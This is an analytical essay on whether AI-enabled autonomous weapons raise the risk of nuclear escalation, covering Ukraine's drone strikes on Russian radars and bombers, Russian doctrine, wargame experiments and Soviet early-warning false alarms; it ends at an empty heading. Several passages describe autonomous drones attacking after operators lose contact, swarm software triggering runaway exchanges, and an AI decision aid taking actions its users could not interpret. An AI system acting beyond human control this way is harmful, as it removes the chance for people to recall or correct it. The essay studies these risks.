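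Officials in Moscow and Beijing tend not to take these dangers very seriously. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov attribute this to a deep-rooted belief, in Russia and elsewhere, that any escalation would be deliberate. Acton and colleagues think this belief makes inadvertent escalation more likely, because leaders who hold it do little to prevent accidents in peacetime and are more inclined in wartime to assume that an ambiguous attack was intentional.

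### What autonomy adds

A strike by crewed aircraft or ordinary missiles could also be mistaken for an attack on nuclear forces. Autonomy matters partly because it makes long-range attacks cheap. A drone that navigates itself doesn't need a skilled pilot or an unbroken radio link, both of which are hard to provide over hostile territory. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. More states can therefore reach sites deep inside a nuclear-armed country and send enough drones for some to get through.

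Target-recognition software also provides little information about what a target is for. It can learn the shape of an Iskander launcher, but the shape does not show whether the warhead inside is nuclear or conventional. A human operator couldn't tell from the same picture either, but may have other information, such as an intelligence report that a missile unit has just collected nuclear warheads, or an order from a nervous government to leave a certain base alone. A drone can use such information only if someone programmed it in before launch.

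The difference is greatest once communication fails. If a drone is designed to keep attacking after it loses contact, its owner can't call it back when new intelligence arrives or the other side telephones with a warning. Jamming, a normal way to defend a base, could then remove the owner's last chance to call off an attack on it.

A country may also be unable to tell whether an adversary pursuing its submarines is after its attack submarines or the ones carrying nuclear missiles. Acton and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with underwater drones, because commanders may use them more aggressively when no crew is at risk.

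### Ukraine's strikes on early-warning radars

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck two sites in Russia's early-warning network, which detects incoming ballistic missiles, in an attack very much like the ones Acton had worried about. Liang (2024) reported in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* that the first strike damaged at least one of two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. The second reached Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-controlled territory, where satellite images showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar. SIPRI describes the drones as AI-enabled, which could mean as little as software that keeps a drone on its route.

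Ukrainian officials said the radars were monitoring Ukrainian forces and tracking drones and missiles. Acton doubted this, largely because of the curvature of the Earth. Ignoring the bending of radio waves, a radar at ground level can detect an object *h* metres high out to about 3.57√*h* km. The limit is 36 km for a drone at 100 metres, but about 800 km for a ballistic missile at 50 km. Acton calculated that Armavir could detect ballistic missiles launched from a narrow part of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea, but could detect drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. Ukraine had begun firing American short-range ballistic missiles at Crimea five weeks earlier, so it may have had a conventional military reason to attack Armavir. A similar reason for attacking Orsk is much harder to find, because the radar there faces away from the war.

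The United States told Ukraine that it was concerned about the strikes. The radars face south, away from the Arctic routes that land-based American missiles would take, but a gap in the warning network could still make Russia more nervous about an attack from the south. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" and blamed the United States for failing to prevent the strikes.

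### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers in an operation that its security service, the SBU, had prepared for 18 months. The SBU smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden containers with remote-controlled roofs. Trucks carried the containers close to the air bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five targets, from the Arctic to the Russian Far East. The attack on the easternmost base, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

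Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Janes compared videos with satellite images and found that the drones had destroyed 12, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. The destroyed aircraft were seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. In *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, Starchak (2025) estimated that Russia would need at least seven years to replace the losses because it builds about one strategic bomber a year.

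Accounts conflict on how autonomous the drones were. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* describes them as finding and striking targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Most other evidence suggests they were less autonomous. The drones could fly to preset points, but Janes thinks operators probably took over for the final approach, using Russia's mobile phone network. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the head of the SBU said that each operator had a specific aircraft to attack. The SBU also said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads detonated automatically at a designated target. The same month, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Ukrainian and Russian drones with machine vision could follow a target but could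 not tell targets apart on their own.

Spider's Web, an operation against nuclear-capable bombers, was therefore mainly a remotely piloted attack with an autonomous backup. People had chosen the target aircraft in advance, so most of the drones were not lethal autonomous weapons in the usual sense. But some drones seem to have kept attacking after their operators lost control.

Human choice may also have limited the attack. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, told Meduza (*Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'*, 2025) that Ukraine seemed to have attacked only the types of bomber Russia was using against it and to have spared the Tu-160s. A drone instructed to attack any heavy bomber would not have made this distinction. The evidence of restraint is mixed, because Ukraine also tried to reach Ukrainka, a major strategic bomber base, and *Russian Strategic Forces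 Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reported that Ukraine claimed to have attacked Tu-160s.

Russia's immediate public response was muted. Ryabkov called on the United States and Britain to stop further escalation, and President Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond. CSIS saw no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

### Drones in Russia's nuclear doctrine

Between the two Ukrainian operations, Russia published a new nuclear doctrine. The Foreign Ministry's official English text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), dated 19 November 2024, lists conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use. One is reliable data that aircraft, missiles or "unmanned" vehicles have taken off in a massive attack and are crossing the Russian border. The equivalent condition in the 2020 version covered only ballistic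 missile launches. The new doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear-armed state takes part in it or supports it, which applies to Ukraine and its Western allies.

Read literally, the drone clause is easy to trigger. In November 2026 a regional governor said that Russian air defences had shot down more than 145 drones in one night's attack, according to Malawi24's *Five Russian warplanes hit in Ukraine strike* (2026). The doctrine does not define "massive", and it deliberately keeps opponents uncertain about when Russia would use nuclear weapons. The clause would not cover the Spider's Web drones, because they took off inside Russia.

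Spider's Web better fits another condition, which covers attacks on critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The 2020 doctrine already had a very similar condition. CSIS thinks the bomber strikes met it. Podvig disagrees, because bombers would play at most a supporting role in Russian retaliation. Warhead estimates support Podvig's view. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,596 warheads deployed on land-based and submarine missiles and only about 200 at bomber bases, so losing seven bombers would hardly weaken its response. The 2024 attacks on radars arguably came closer to meeting the condition, because launch on warning depends on such radars.

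Kristensen and colleagues say the new wording could mean a lower threshold for nuclear use, but that it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans. So far, Russia has clearly not treated the text as a set of automatic triggers.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its war with Russia is a poor test of what happens when both sides have them. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is closer to the case that worries Acton. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and for the first time the two countries sent large numbers of drones against each other. India said Pakistan had launched 300 to 400 in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian Harops, Israeli-made drones that can circle before diving onto a target such as a radar. India said it had knocked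 out an air-defence system at Lahore.

An attack on air defences is a normal way to prepare for further conventional raids, but it could also prepare for an attack on nuclear forces. On 10 May Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The Pakistani military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that a meeting had taken place or was planned. A ceasefire followed the same day.

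It is hard to say how much the drones contributed to the danger. Missiles caused the most worrying incident, and neither government has explained how autonomous its drones were. The reported call for a meeting may have been a real precaution or a signal to Washington to intervene. SIPRI notes that India typically stores its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime, so it would take longer to act on a false alarm.

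### Why has nobody used a nuclear weapon?

None of these attacks led to nuclear use. One explanation is that the nuclear threshold is higher than people feared. Starchak argues that Spider's Web proved such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war. Russia uses its bombers mostly to fire conventional missiles, so they have become conventional targets, and its nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States.

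The other explanation is luck, or at least too little data. Suppose there have been ten attacks serious enough to count, each with a 2 percent risk of nuclear use. The chance that none would lead to nuclear use is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. If the risk were only 0.1 percent each time, the chance would be about 99 percent. Ten attacks without nuclear use are only 1.2 times as likely under the lower risk, so they are weak evidence for it over the higher one. Ruling out a 1 percent risk with 95 percent confidence would require about 300 independent cases without nuclear use.

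If Russia had come close to using nuclear weapons, one would also expect to see intermediate steps, such as mobile missiles leaving their bases or warheads moving out of storage. Some of this could happen in secret, but Kristensen and colleagues found no indication in 2026 that Russia normally keeps warheads on its shorter-range launchers. They did find that Russia had moved its bombers, with most of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka and the Tu-160s scattered among several bases. These moves were sensible precautions against further drone attacks and do not suggest that Russia expected a nuclear attack.

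The higher-threshold reading is therefore fairly convincing for Ukrainian attacks on Russian bombers, but it does not extend easily to other wars. Russia had little reason to fear that a Ukrainian strike was the start of a nuclear attack, because Ukraine could not launch one. In terms of the earlier calculation, Russia's estimate of that risk began near zero, and even strong evidence would have left it low. An American strike on the same bases would be quite different, because the United States could follow it with nuclear weapons. CSIS found that Russia had usually reacted mildly to Ukraine's use of its own drones, and more strongly when it saw Western involvement. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia in November 2024, Russia launched a new nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine.

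Governments may also draw too broad a lesson from this experience. Starchak explains that Russian planners had left their bombers in the open partly because they assumed that fear of a nuclear response would deter any attack. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* stresses that Russia's warnings did not stop Ukraine. Another country might conclude that it can safely attack nuclear-capable forces too, and unknowingly cross the threshold for a nuclear response.

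Ukraine has continued to strike such forces. *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* (Antena 3, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported that drones wrecked three more Tu-95s at the Engels base in July and August 2026, one of them reportedly a training aircraft. In November Ukraine said it had damaged five aircraft at Savasleyka, a base for the MiG-31s that launch Kinzhal missiles. *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* (Cole, 2026) noted that Moscow had not commented. Ukraine's defence minister also said its forces had hit 16 ballistic-missile launchers in recent months, but did not name the type.

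Russia's efforts to protect its bombers may have created a more dangerous target. In September 2026 an account that tracks satellite images counted 39 Tu-95s and 11 Tu-160s at Ukrainka, the base that Ukraine's trucks failed to reach in 2025. That is roughly five sixths of the heavy bombers that Kristensen and colleagues think Russia has.

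## Do autonomous weapons make crises harder to contain?

After each Ukrainian strike on its radars and bombers, Russia had days or weeks to decide how to respond. Altmann and Sauer worry about a crisis in which weapons respond to each other within a fraction of a second. Two hostile swarms of drones might start fighting before any commander knew, leaving leaders on both sides with a battle that neither had ordered. Experiments with drones are more reassuring, because officers who lose a drone in a simulated crisis respond much more mildly than officers who lose a crewed aircraft. But those officers had half an hour to think, and a battle between swarms might leave no time.

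### When weapons react to each other

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides expect war and have sent their drone swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software has to determine almost instantly whether the other is attacking, since the side that waits may lose its drones before it can use them. The software might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket's flame, or a sudden turn by the other swarm for the start of an attack. If its swarm then fires, the opposing software has a real attack to respond to. This resembles Schelling's problem of reciprocal fear, but with software in place of governments and no time to gather more evidence.

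GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which Horowitz examined two properties of autonomous weapons: they may operate faster, and people may have less control over what they do in battle. A weapon can have one property without the other. The Phalanx gun is extremely fast, but it defends only against threats close to its ship. The CAPTOR torpedo can wait a long time before it attacks, but it may be unsupervised when it does. A swarm authorised to counter-attack would have both properties.

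Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, judges a failure by how much damage a system could do before a person corrects it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The batteries' human operators made these mistakes, but they regained control before the system repeated them many more times. A fully autonomous version could have kept firing until it ran out of missiles. Every weapon of the same type might also share the fault, so many could fail at once.

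Armed forces can't properly rehearse an encounter between swarms, because neither side has a copy of its rival's software. Leys gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best human player of the board game Go in 2017. When AlphaGo played against itself, it developed strategies that experts found alien. A military system might similarly develop a strategy of striking first that its commanders hadn't foreseen. Experience would be of limited help, because both sides would keep replacing their software to stay ahead, and the lessons of one encounter might not apply to the next.

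Even a very reliable system will eventually fail if it has enough opportunities. Suppose each close encounter between two swarms has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off an exchange of fire. Over 10,000 encounters, the chance of at least one exchange is about 63 percent.

### A simple model of a runaway exchange

Suppose that two sides, A and B, each fire in proportion to what they have just seen the other fire. A fires 1.2 shots for every shot it detects, and B fires 1.1. In each round A responds to B and then B responds to A, so B's fire grows by a factor of

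1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32.

After ten rounds it has grown by a factor of 1.32¹⁰, or about 16. If A's sensors falsely report ten shots at the start, B will fire about 160 real shots in the tenth round.

If A fires only 0.9 shots for every shot it detects, while B still fires 1.1, the product is 0.99 and the exchange slowly fades. After ten rounds, B's fire has fallen to about 90 percent of the level A first reported.

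In general, the exchange grows if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. B's software is the same in both examples, so B can't learn from testing its own weapons whether an exchange would keep growing. That also depends on A's multiplier, which A has strong reasons to keep secret.

An exchange that fades can still do a lot of damage. If the second example ran to its end, the false report of ten shots would lead A to fire 9/(1 − 0.99) = 900 shots and B to fire 990. If A instead fired one shot for every two it detected, the product would be 0.55 and the totals would be only about 11 and 12. A side that wants to contain false alarms quickly has to respond with much less force than it detects. But following the same rule would mean responding weakly to a real attack, so a military might reject it.

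Speed matters because it determines how many rounds take place before someone intervenes. Suppose a supervisor needs five minutes to notice the exchange, understand it and stop it. If each round takes an hour, the supervisor can stop the exchange during the first round, but if each takes 30 seconds, ten rounds will take place first. Autonomy can therefore make a crisis more dangerous by shortening the rounds, even if neither side's rules become more aggressive.

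Distance limits how short a round can be. A drone flying at 120 km/h takes 30 seconds to cross 1 km but 50 minutes to cross 100 km. Escalation at machine speed is therefore most plausible when opposing forces are very close, or in cyber and electronic warfare, where an attack arrives almost instantly. Both sides would also run out of drones, which the model doesn't account for. But real software might not respond in proportion. If it were programmed to launch everything once losses passed a certain level, a fading exchange could suddenly become a very large one.

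The mechanism also needs two sides with autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer accept that it would not operate against an opponent that had none.

### Stock markets have an emergency stop

A similar runaway exchange has already happened in commerce. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs, reacting to each other, drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The price climbed for weeks before one of the sellers intervened. Altmann and Sauer note that the episode did no harm, since nobody bought the book.

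The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 was faster and more serious. The Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. As Scharre recounts, US regulators initially traced the crash to a program that made a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than people can react, then drove prices down further.

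Other investigators have disputed this explanation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct was significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Independent research points to several causes. The possibility of manipulation matters for the military comparison because an enemy would have a strong motive to learn how a swarm reacts and deliberately provoke it. Leys points out that making autonomous weapons more predictable does not solve this problem, since a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable one.

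Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre called the military equivalent of a stock market crash a "flash war". Stock exchanges have "circuit breakers" that automatically suspend trading for everyone at once when prices fall too quickly. They operate a handful of times on an average day, and on one day in August 2015 they operated more than 1,000 times. Scharre argues that no referee can call "time out" in a war.

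An army could build a circuit breaker into its own weapons. In the model, B can end the exchange by not firing, because A only responds to what B does. But B does not know that A is following this rule, and if A is really attacking, B will have switched off its defences during the attack. An outside authority removes this risk by stopping both sides at the same time. Rivals can agree in advance on rules for encounters between their drones, but nobody can force them to follow those rules during a battle.

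The comparison with markets has weaknesses. Trading programs share a marketplace and have access to the same prices, while weapons have to detect each other with imperfect sensors. A program can also place another order at almost no cost, but a drone that explodes can't be used again. The 2010 crash is good evidence that fast programs built by competitors can produce a result none of those competitors wanted, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen between armed forces or how far the fighting would go.

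### Losing too quickly to decide

For a battle between swarms to become a nuclear war, someone would still have to decide to use a nuclear weapon, unless the fighting damaged nuclear forces or a government had already loosened its control over them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz explains why a government might adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, which means giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. If AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They may also fear that an attack would kill them or cut them off from their forces. Both policies make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by striking quickly. But launch on warning leaves less time to discover a false alarm, and pre-delegation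 increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely more on intuition and less on deliberate reasoning. A leader might therefore make a worse decision in a fast war even if there were enough time to make a good one.

Horowitz also sets out the reply that fast conventional defeat is a familiar problem for nuclear planners. Nuclear war plans often begin with a conventional war that is going badly, so governments have already thought about making decisions quickly and under great stress. A rapid conventional defeat also need not undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country whose army has collapsed can still threaten retaliation if its nuclear forces have survived.

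This reply is convincing for many wars. Suppose a government needs six hours to consult its ministers and allies before it uses a nuclear weapon. If AI shortens a losing campaign from ten days to five, the government still has plenty of time. Even if its drones lose a battle in ten minutes, the enemy's troops may need days to occupy its territory. Faster fighting removes the chance to deliberate only if it leaves the government less than six hours before the decisive moment.

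The reply is weaker for a government that shares command systems between its nuclear and conventional forces, because a fast conventional attack could disable both, and for a government that expects to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Horowitz suggests that Russia may rely on nuclear weapons earlier than the United States would, because it sees its conventional forces as inferior. So far this is an argument about incentives, and Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

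### What happens when someone shoots down a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, wanted to know whether the absence of a crew explained the difference. The two incidents also differed in other ways, so comparing them was not enough to find out.

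For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames that were identical except for the type of aircraft lost. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to teams of three to five. The games took place at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017, according to *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019).

Each team played American military planners helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brought down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died. Every team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

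| What the teams did or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to reduce Katunia's military capability | 0 | 3 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

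The four teams that lost a drone all responded to the attack, but none launched strikes. One moved later flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another planned to send fighter escorts with future drones and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Some participants joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." By contrast, an army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off".

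Concern about looking weak was about equally common in both groups, so it doesn't explain why only one group chose strikes. The groups differed more clearly in their goals. Teams whose scenario included American deaths wanted to reduce Katunia's ability to attack again, and some also wanted to punish it.

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for most statistical purposes, but the split is unlikely to be chance. Suppose three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost. There are 35 ways to choose which three teams lose a crewed aircraft, and only one matches the three that would strike anyway. The chance of a perfect split is therefore 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

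The crew always died in the wargames, so the results could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of losing its crew. To separate the two, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident, varying whether the aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot died, escaped or was captured. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a piloted aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

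The difference in price between an MC-12 ($17 million) and a Predator (just over $4 million) could also explain the teams' responses, but the teams that lost an MC-12 did not mention its price. A real incident also counts against this explanation. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of a military strike. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board and said this made a big difference. This was one president's decision, but it closely matches what the wargame teams did.

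### More incidents, but milder ones

Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drone operations are less likely to grow into larger conflicts than similar operations with crewed aircraft. But leaders use force in more situations when they don't have to risk a pilot, and their opponents feel freer to shoot back. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg said these confrontations were "not necessarily escalating".

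In a review of the book, Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never adds up these two effects. The book's evidence includes the 28-person wargames, seven survey experiments and historical cases of American and Israeli operations. In one survey, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening crewed Su-25 jet. This evidence shows how people respond to a single incident, but a country's total risk also depends on how many incidents occur.

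Drones reduce the overall risk of war only if they cut the danger of each incident by a larger factor than they increase the number of incidents. Suppose that with crewed aircraft two rivals have ten incidents in a decade, each with a 3 percent chance of leading to a serious war. The chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent. If drones cut the danger of each incident to 1 percent but tripled the number of incidents to 30, the total risk would still be about 26 percent. With 50 incidents it would be about 40 percent. Nobody has measured both factors for the same pair of rivals.

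Alnajar also notes that the book's systematic case studies stop in May 2022, before Russia's large drone attacks on Ukrainian cities and Iran's drone and missile attack in April 2024. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 also came later. Drones did not start it, and it is hard to know whether they delayed India's missile strike on the Nur Khan air base or prepared the way for it.

According to New Books Network's *Erik Lin-Greenberg, "The Remote Revolution"*, Lin-Greenberg's book describes drones as adding rungs to the "escalation ladder", the series of steps by which a conflict intensifies. An extra rung gives leaders another place to stop, but it also makes the next step up seem smaller.

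### RAND's wargame with autonomous weapons

In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, both sides had autonomous weapons, which brings it closer to Altmann and Sauer's scenario. China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed. RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the game.

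The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, has published an account of the game's main turns:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held a large naval exercise near disputed islands and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
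3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
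7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

Wong recalled that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody much caring. The first human deaths made it "a different game". This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that people respond more strongly to the loss of a crew. But restraint over uncrewed losses can fail. China may have thought it was taking little risk by attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft, and those attacks led its opponents to sink a submarine with people on board.

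Misunderstanding is a more obvious cause of the escalation in this account than speed. The Americans didn't understand why an AI had chosen the single-ship blockade, and China and its opponents disagreed about how serious it was to destroy an uncrewed vehicle. Both misunderstandings could have happened even with hours or days between moves. The game therefore supports a wider worry about autonomous weapons than the runaway exchange does, since people may misread a machine's action even when they have time to think about it.

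According to RAND's analysis, escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can hold back and the losses cause less anger. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. The American and Japanese side was closer to the safer arrangement, and China to the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement was a military disadvantage because it let China determine when the conflict would escalate. A government that keeps people in control may therefore face pressure to give up some of that control.

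Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were in order to show resolve. A government that lets its weapons fire without human approval is warning its rival that it may not be able to hold them back. The warning works only if the rival knows about the change, but Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomous and remotely controlled weapons may look identical from outside, since the difference can be a single software setting. China's lack of response to the autonomous missile defences may be an example of a failed signal. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially an enemy's attempts to de-escalate.

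RAND played a single scenario and had no matching game without autonomous weapons, so its results can't show how much autonomy contributed to the outcome. Different players might also have stopped escalating earlier. Lin-Greenberg's design is stronger on both points, but it tested a narrower question.

### From remote control to autonomy

Lin-Greenberg's main finding probably applies to the loss of an autonomous weapon. People responded mildly to the loss of a drone because nobody was on board, and nobody would be on board a drone flown by software either. If Iran shot down an autonomous American drone, the president could give the same reason for restraint as in 2019.

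The finding applies less well when the autonomous weapon is the attacker. In the wargames, the lost aircraft was unarmed. If an autonomous drone killed 20 sailors, their government would be responding to 20 deaths, and it would not matter that the drone had no crew. The drone's owner could say that it had malfunctioned. That might help both sides avoid escalation, since a government can forgive an accident more easily than a deliberate attack. But a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing, so the victim might not believe it.

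The experiments also can't test the runaway exchange, because the participants who showed restraint had time to talk. On one team that had lost a drone, a participant asked whether to escalate to deter Katunia, and a teammate replied that they did not want to start a war. In a battle between swarms, the first several rounds might be over before anyone could have that discussion.

Programmers could try to build the officers' restraint into the software, for example by forbidding a swarm to fire at a crewed ship in retaliation for lost drones. This would reduce one side's multiplier in the model, but the rule would help only if the software could reliably tell crewed targets from uncrewed ones. An enemy who discovered the rule could also destroy drones at little risk. Lin-Greenberg found a similar problem in another wargame, where human players were more willing to shoot drones down when they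 expected little retaliation.

Nuclear crises differ even more from what the experiments tested. The participants were American and mostly considered a border dispute in which a reconnaissance aircraft was a minor loss. They were also military planners, whereas a political leader would normally decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if an enemy keeps attacking drones, particularly if the losses seriously reduce a country's ability to fight.

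A government may also respond strongly to the loss of an uncrewed machine if the machine is important enough. An early-warning satellite has no crew, yet its loss could be one of the most alarming events in a war between nuclear-armed states. A government that lost an underwater drone guarding its missile submarines would probably take the loss seriously, because it would have to consider whether the submarines were the next target.

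## Would threatened states automate nuclear warning and launch?

A government that fears for its missile submarines or early-warning satellites can try to compensate with automation. Software might recognise an attack sooner, and an automatic launch system might retaliate even after the attack had killed the country's leaders. If AI in conventional forces caused the fear, either step would be a nuclear spillover. The Soviet Union considered both steps during the Cold War, and the systems it built and those it refused to build are the best evidence available.

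### From infrared light to an alarm

A warning satellite looks for the hot exhaust of a rocket engine. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe how American satellites of the period turned that light into an alert:

1. A telescope with a line of about 6,000 infrared sensors sweeps across the Earth every 10 seconds. Each sensor measures the light from squares about 1 km wide.
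2. Software on the satellite subtracts the slowly varying part of the signal, which is natural background.
3. If what remains exceeds a preset threshold, the satellite sends it to the ground.
4. Computers compare each bright square with the same square 10 seconds earlier and later. A missile has usually moved into another square by then, while most natural flashes have hardly moved.

Designers have to balance missed missiles against false alarms, because a lower detection threshold would pick up fainter missiles but also more sunlight. The satellites detect wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the lower atmosphere blocks most reflected sunlight. The same absorption also hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 km, about a minute into a 25- to 30-minute flight.

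Radars detect missiles later than satellites do, because the missiles must first rise above the horizon. Radars alone might have given Soviet leaders 15 minutes to decide what to do, and satellites might have extended this to 30.

The alarm then goes to people. Podvig (2025) reconstructs the Soviet procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The system labelled each alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The alarm passed through the command centres of the early-warning army and the air defence forces to the General Staff, whose duty officer would set up a conference call with the country's leaders. They could issue a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels that carry a launch order but did not order a launch. They would then normally wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

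AI could help pick out a rocket from a cluttered background or combine faint signals from satellites and radars. Developers would have plenty of real data on harmless events, since Russian satellites sent nearly all their raw images to the ground and built up a long record of natural flashes. But there is no real data on nuclear attacks, and Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, which makes an undetected flaw more likely.

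### The night of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Tensions were high, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

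Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches. Petrov also expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust a system that had entered service only nine months before. He reported a false alarm. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) quotes him as saying of the moment, "I felt like I was sitting on a hot frying pan."

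The cause was probably sunlight. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, so that rockets would stand out against black space and the long path through the air would weaken reflected sunlight. But that night the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite lined up. Forden and colleagues think high clouds then acted like mirrors, so the shallow angle greatly increased the reflected sunlight it was meant to reduce. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began to watch the same missile fields from a second satellite position, where the same reflection could not cause a false alarm.

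Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine, but Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". The first alarm had apparently gone to the General Staff automatically, so Petrov could not have withheld it. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and nothing suggests that it was preparing to act on this one. Even if it had believed the alarm, it would at most have had the preliminary command sent.

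Podvig relies on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available, but the argument about procedure is convincing. Petrov's judgment mattered, but so did a policy of waiting for explosions, which gave everyone else time to find the mistake. Under launch on warning, the same alarm would have been much more dangerous. Russia's recent doctrines allow launch on warning, although Podvig doubts it has become the preferred option.

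### What is one alarm worth?

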